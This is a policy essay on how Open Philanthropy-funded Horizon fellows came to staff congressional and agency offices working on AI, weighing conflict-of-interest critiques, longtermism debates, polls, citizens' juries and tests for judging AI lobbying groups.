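In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A newsletter by Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, gives the main findings. Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI with Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. So did Richard Blumenthal, who sat on the committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees that help to write AI rules. Lazzaro says this is legal because a 1970 law on government staffing lets nonprofits pay such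 salaries.

These facts show that the fellows had access, but not that any of them wrote a clause or changed a vote. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, go further and treat Heinrich's office as proof of a direct channel of influence, because the fellow arrived in 2022 and Schumer later picked Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so Schumer already had an obvious reason to pick him.

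Lazzaro also calls the influence covert, which seems too strong for the first class of fellows. Open Philanthropy's website lists every fellow and host, though a voter in New Mexico would have had to know to look there.

The New American, a right-wing magazine that drew on Politico's report, carried the funder's reply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon's staff had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had run the project independently from the beginning and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

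This is easier to believe of the later classes than of the first, which carried Open Philanthropy's name and recruited through its website. But a donor can gain influence without giving orders, by funding a programme whose staff already share its outlook and expecting them to find similar people. Zwetsloot had come from a Georgetown think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, and before that had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017. Nothing in that career is improper, but a rule against taking donors' instructions doesn't prevent this kind of influence.

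### The fellowship since then

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article also has the best evidence so far that fellows have worked on policies their funders like. Many effective altruists favour restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Horizon wrote in a profile of one fellow that she worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She was later offered a job in government.

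The newspaper's other example is weaker. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final act. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and that some have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

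Horizon's records could settle some of this. Some offices must have wanted a fellow but lost the candidate to another host. A researcher could compare the bills those offices later supported with the bills supported by offices that got a fellow. That would be much better evidence than the order of events in a single senator's career. Some critics suspected that the aim was a federal licensing law, but Congress had still not passed one three years after Politico's report.

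Horizon's funding has grown a lot. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to the institute between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave 39% of it. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. The filings name the fund but not the account holder, so outsiders can't tell who gave most of Horizon's money, or whether some of it came from the same couple. According to the grants site fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government funding, but a founder of an AI company could give privately through such an account without breaking that rule.

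Horizon was still expanding in 2026. Its call for the next class, posted on a Rutgers careers page, was open to people who could start by August 2027 and required no policy experience.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of this network want different things, and some would oppose the laws that others want. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is about which risks get attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If preventing extinction would save a trillion future lives, a 1% chance of preventing it counts as saving ten billion, which is more than everyone now alive. By that arithmetic, a faulty program refusing somebody a loan will always matter less. They add that the 1% is only somebody's opinion, since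 there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to estimate it.

Müller and Spielkamp are right about the 1%, but the argument for worrying about extinction doesn't need the trillion. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which should alarm even a legislator who never thinks about the distant future. They also say that long-term risks suit companies because they don't threaten current business models. That may be true of a research grant, but it is false of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would cost OpenAI far more than any audit for discrimination.

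In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim with three survey experiments on 10,800 people. Participants who saw headlines about AI and human extinction became more worried about extinction but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Senators may differ from survey participants, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, while a person can worry about many things at once. But the laws in the earlier cases show little sign of crowding out either. The EU, for example, covered both hiring software and frontier models in one act.

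### Who gets to say what "safe" means

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the technical research agenda could not answer the most important questions about AI safety, and that researchers also had to study the people and institutions around AI systems. Their objection would apply even if everyone agreed to work on preventing human extinction.

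Suppose an engineer finds that a model helps with a dangerous virus once in every 10,000 attempts. The engineer is the right person to measure that rate, but has no special authority to decide whether it is low enough to release the model. That decision requires weighing the risk against the benefits, and the people who bear the risk may weigh them differently from the people who sell the model. A technical fellow who tells a senator that a model is "safe" may have made that decision without either of them noticing.

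Horizon's defence is that the senator remains in charge. Victoria Houed, who worked in the House Speaker's office through a similar programme, told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that she found rank and committee seats mattered more in Congress than good ideas. So a fellow can't do much without a member's agreement. But a member with no other source of advice isn't choosing very freely, so the number of sources matters.

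### Fear as a business strategy

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its heavier requirements.

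This kind of capture works only if a rule costs a company's rivals more than it costs the company, so the rule's details matter more than who supports it. SB 53 spares small companies, which makes it poorly suited to crushing start-ups. Anthropic also endorsed the bill only in September 2025, more than a year and a half after Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 with the help of three nonprofits. A company can welcome a rule it did nothing to write, so Sacks had a better case for questioning Anthropic's motives than for holding it responsible for the laws.

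The AI researcher Deborah Raji makes a more plausible version of this argument, about licensing. In remarks quoted by The New American, she argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Her objection would also have applied to Hibbard's licences. Exempting small developers would help, but the exemption would leave a serious gap if a small developer could build something dangerous.

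The accusation had spread by the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the movement, claims that a network of donors and nonprofits used that summer's incidents to win support for a slowdown. It reports that two nonprofits helped organise the July letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed.

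That is ordinary campaigning, and the letter was public. Much of the rest consists of old jobs, political donations and a forum account that one organiser has had since 2015. The article also names Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark. Still, readers of an open letter from employees may assume that nobody organised it, and knowing who did would help them judge it.

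### Who else pays for advice

Others besides safety donors also pay to inform Congress. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. When congressional staff lack technical knowledge, company briefings supply it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs a fellowship to train conservative staff in AI policy. TechCongress, the programme that placed Houed, has put 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder copied the idea from a health charity that sends medical professionals to Capitol Hill.

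Some members of Congress have their own financial interests in AI. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* reports, based on financial disclosures, that at least 106 members, or their spouses or dependent children, hold investments in AI companies or their suppliers. At least 44 of the members with AI shares sit on committees that deal with subjects such as AI safety, chips and trade with China.

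Horizon's supporters can fairly ask why critics single it out, but it isn't small compared with corporate lobbying operations. It received an average of $10 million a year from 2022 to 2024, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025, although its money also pays for think-tank fellows and career advice. And if Google's lobbyists ignore a voter, it doesn't help him that a donor-funded fellow does the same.

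Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Strictly banning such work would remove most AI specialists from Congress, since nearly all of their funders have an interest in AI. Requiring disclosure instead would drive out fewer of them. Each office could publish its fellows' names, their funders, the bills they work on, and the original donors behind any donor-advised fund. Congress could also pay for more specialists itself. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships aren't a long-term solution and that government needs permanent experts of its own.

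The new Congress will soon need AI advisers. Some incoming House committee leaders have been lobbying against a single select panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. If they succeed, several committees will each need somebody who understands AI, and outside groups will want to supply one.

### What opinion polls can tell a legislator

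Safety groups often reply that the public is on their side anyway. American polls mostly support them.

| Pollster and date of survey | Sample | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Is it a greater concern that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed |
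| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible |

Pew published its result in 2025, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) still quoted the 58% the following February, eighteen months after the interviews. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the answer that most people gave in its poll, so that poll deserves a little more suspicion than the others.

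Gallup's question is the most useful because it mentions a downside, though without specifying how large. Someone who would accept a model arriving six months late might refuse to wait thirty years for a cancer drug. The 80% would also include supporters of SB 53, supporters of SB 1047, and people who wanted Sanders and Casar to send executives to prison. Pew's 58% presumably includes some people who fear fake videos and have never heard of superintelligence.

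Consent requires more than a favorable answer to a poll. A patient who consents to an operation knows which operation it is, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are, and can still refuse on the morning of the surgery. A person answering a pollster has perhaps twenty seconds, can't add an option the pollster left out, and can't withdraw the answer when a lobbyist quotes it in support of a bill. The polls do refute the claim that safety groups are forcing rules on a public that doesn't want any, but a senator can't use them to decide which rules to write.

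### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives a small group of ordinary people several days to hear witnesses, argue and decide. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two in England in 2019 and described them in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered AI systems that would diagnose strokes, match kidney donors with patients, screen job applicants, or help decide which offenders should go to rehabilitation. They had to say how much accuracy they would give up for a system that could explain its decisions.

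In the two medical cases, one of which involved stroke, the jurors preferred accuracy, even from a machine they couldn't understand. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much, and they weren't willing to trust such a machine with a job application. A poll asking whether AI should explain its decisions would probably show a large majority in favor but not this difference, which a legislator could use.

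Thirty-six people in England can't represent a country, and these juries met before ChatGPT was released and didn't discuss extinction. The organisers of a jury also choose the witnesses, which gives them some of the power that critics dislike in Horizon. A jury on superintelligence should therefore let opponents choose some of the witnesses. It might hear from MIRI, AlgorithmWatch, an AI company and a cancer specialist, and then say how many years of slower medical progress it would accept to cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5%. A poll can't sensibly ask that, because most people would need a day to decide whether they believed the 10% figure. The jury would only advise, and elected representatives would have to vote on its recommendations.

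### Tests for any group

A reader can start judging a group that lobbies on AI by checking who funds it, which anyone should be able to find out. Horizon only partly meets that standard, because its largest single donor is public but the people behind most of its other funding are not. Public First Action, which favors stricter rules, doesn't disclose its donors. Neither does the Innovation Council, a pro-industry group that reportedly planned to spend $100 million on the midterms and that Sacks endorsed, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

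The group should also make the same arguments in public that it makes in private. MIRI does well here, since anyone can read its draft treaty, including the parts about bombing data centres. The Innovation Council does badly. Popular Information found that the group had made, and then taken offline, web pages calling worries about AI safety and lost jobs "hoaxes". Horizon takes no positions, so the test applies to its fellows and their hosts, who could say which bills the fellows worked on.

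Finally, the group should accept defeat, though it can try again through the same process. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener got a weaker bill through the same legislature. When the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, the White House instead tried to get much of the same result by executive order. This test is hardest for people who think that losing means extinction, because they have the best reason to look for a way around the vote. Before taking them on, a legislator should ask what they would do if the public heard their whole case and still said no.
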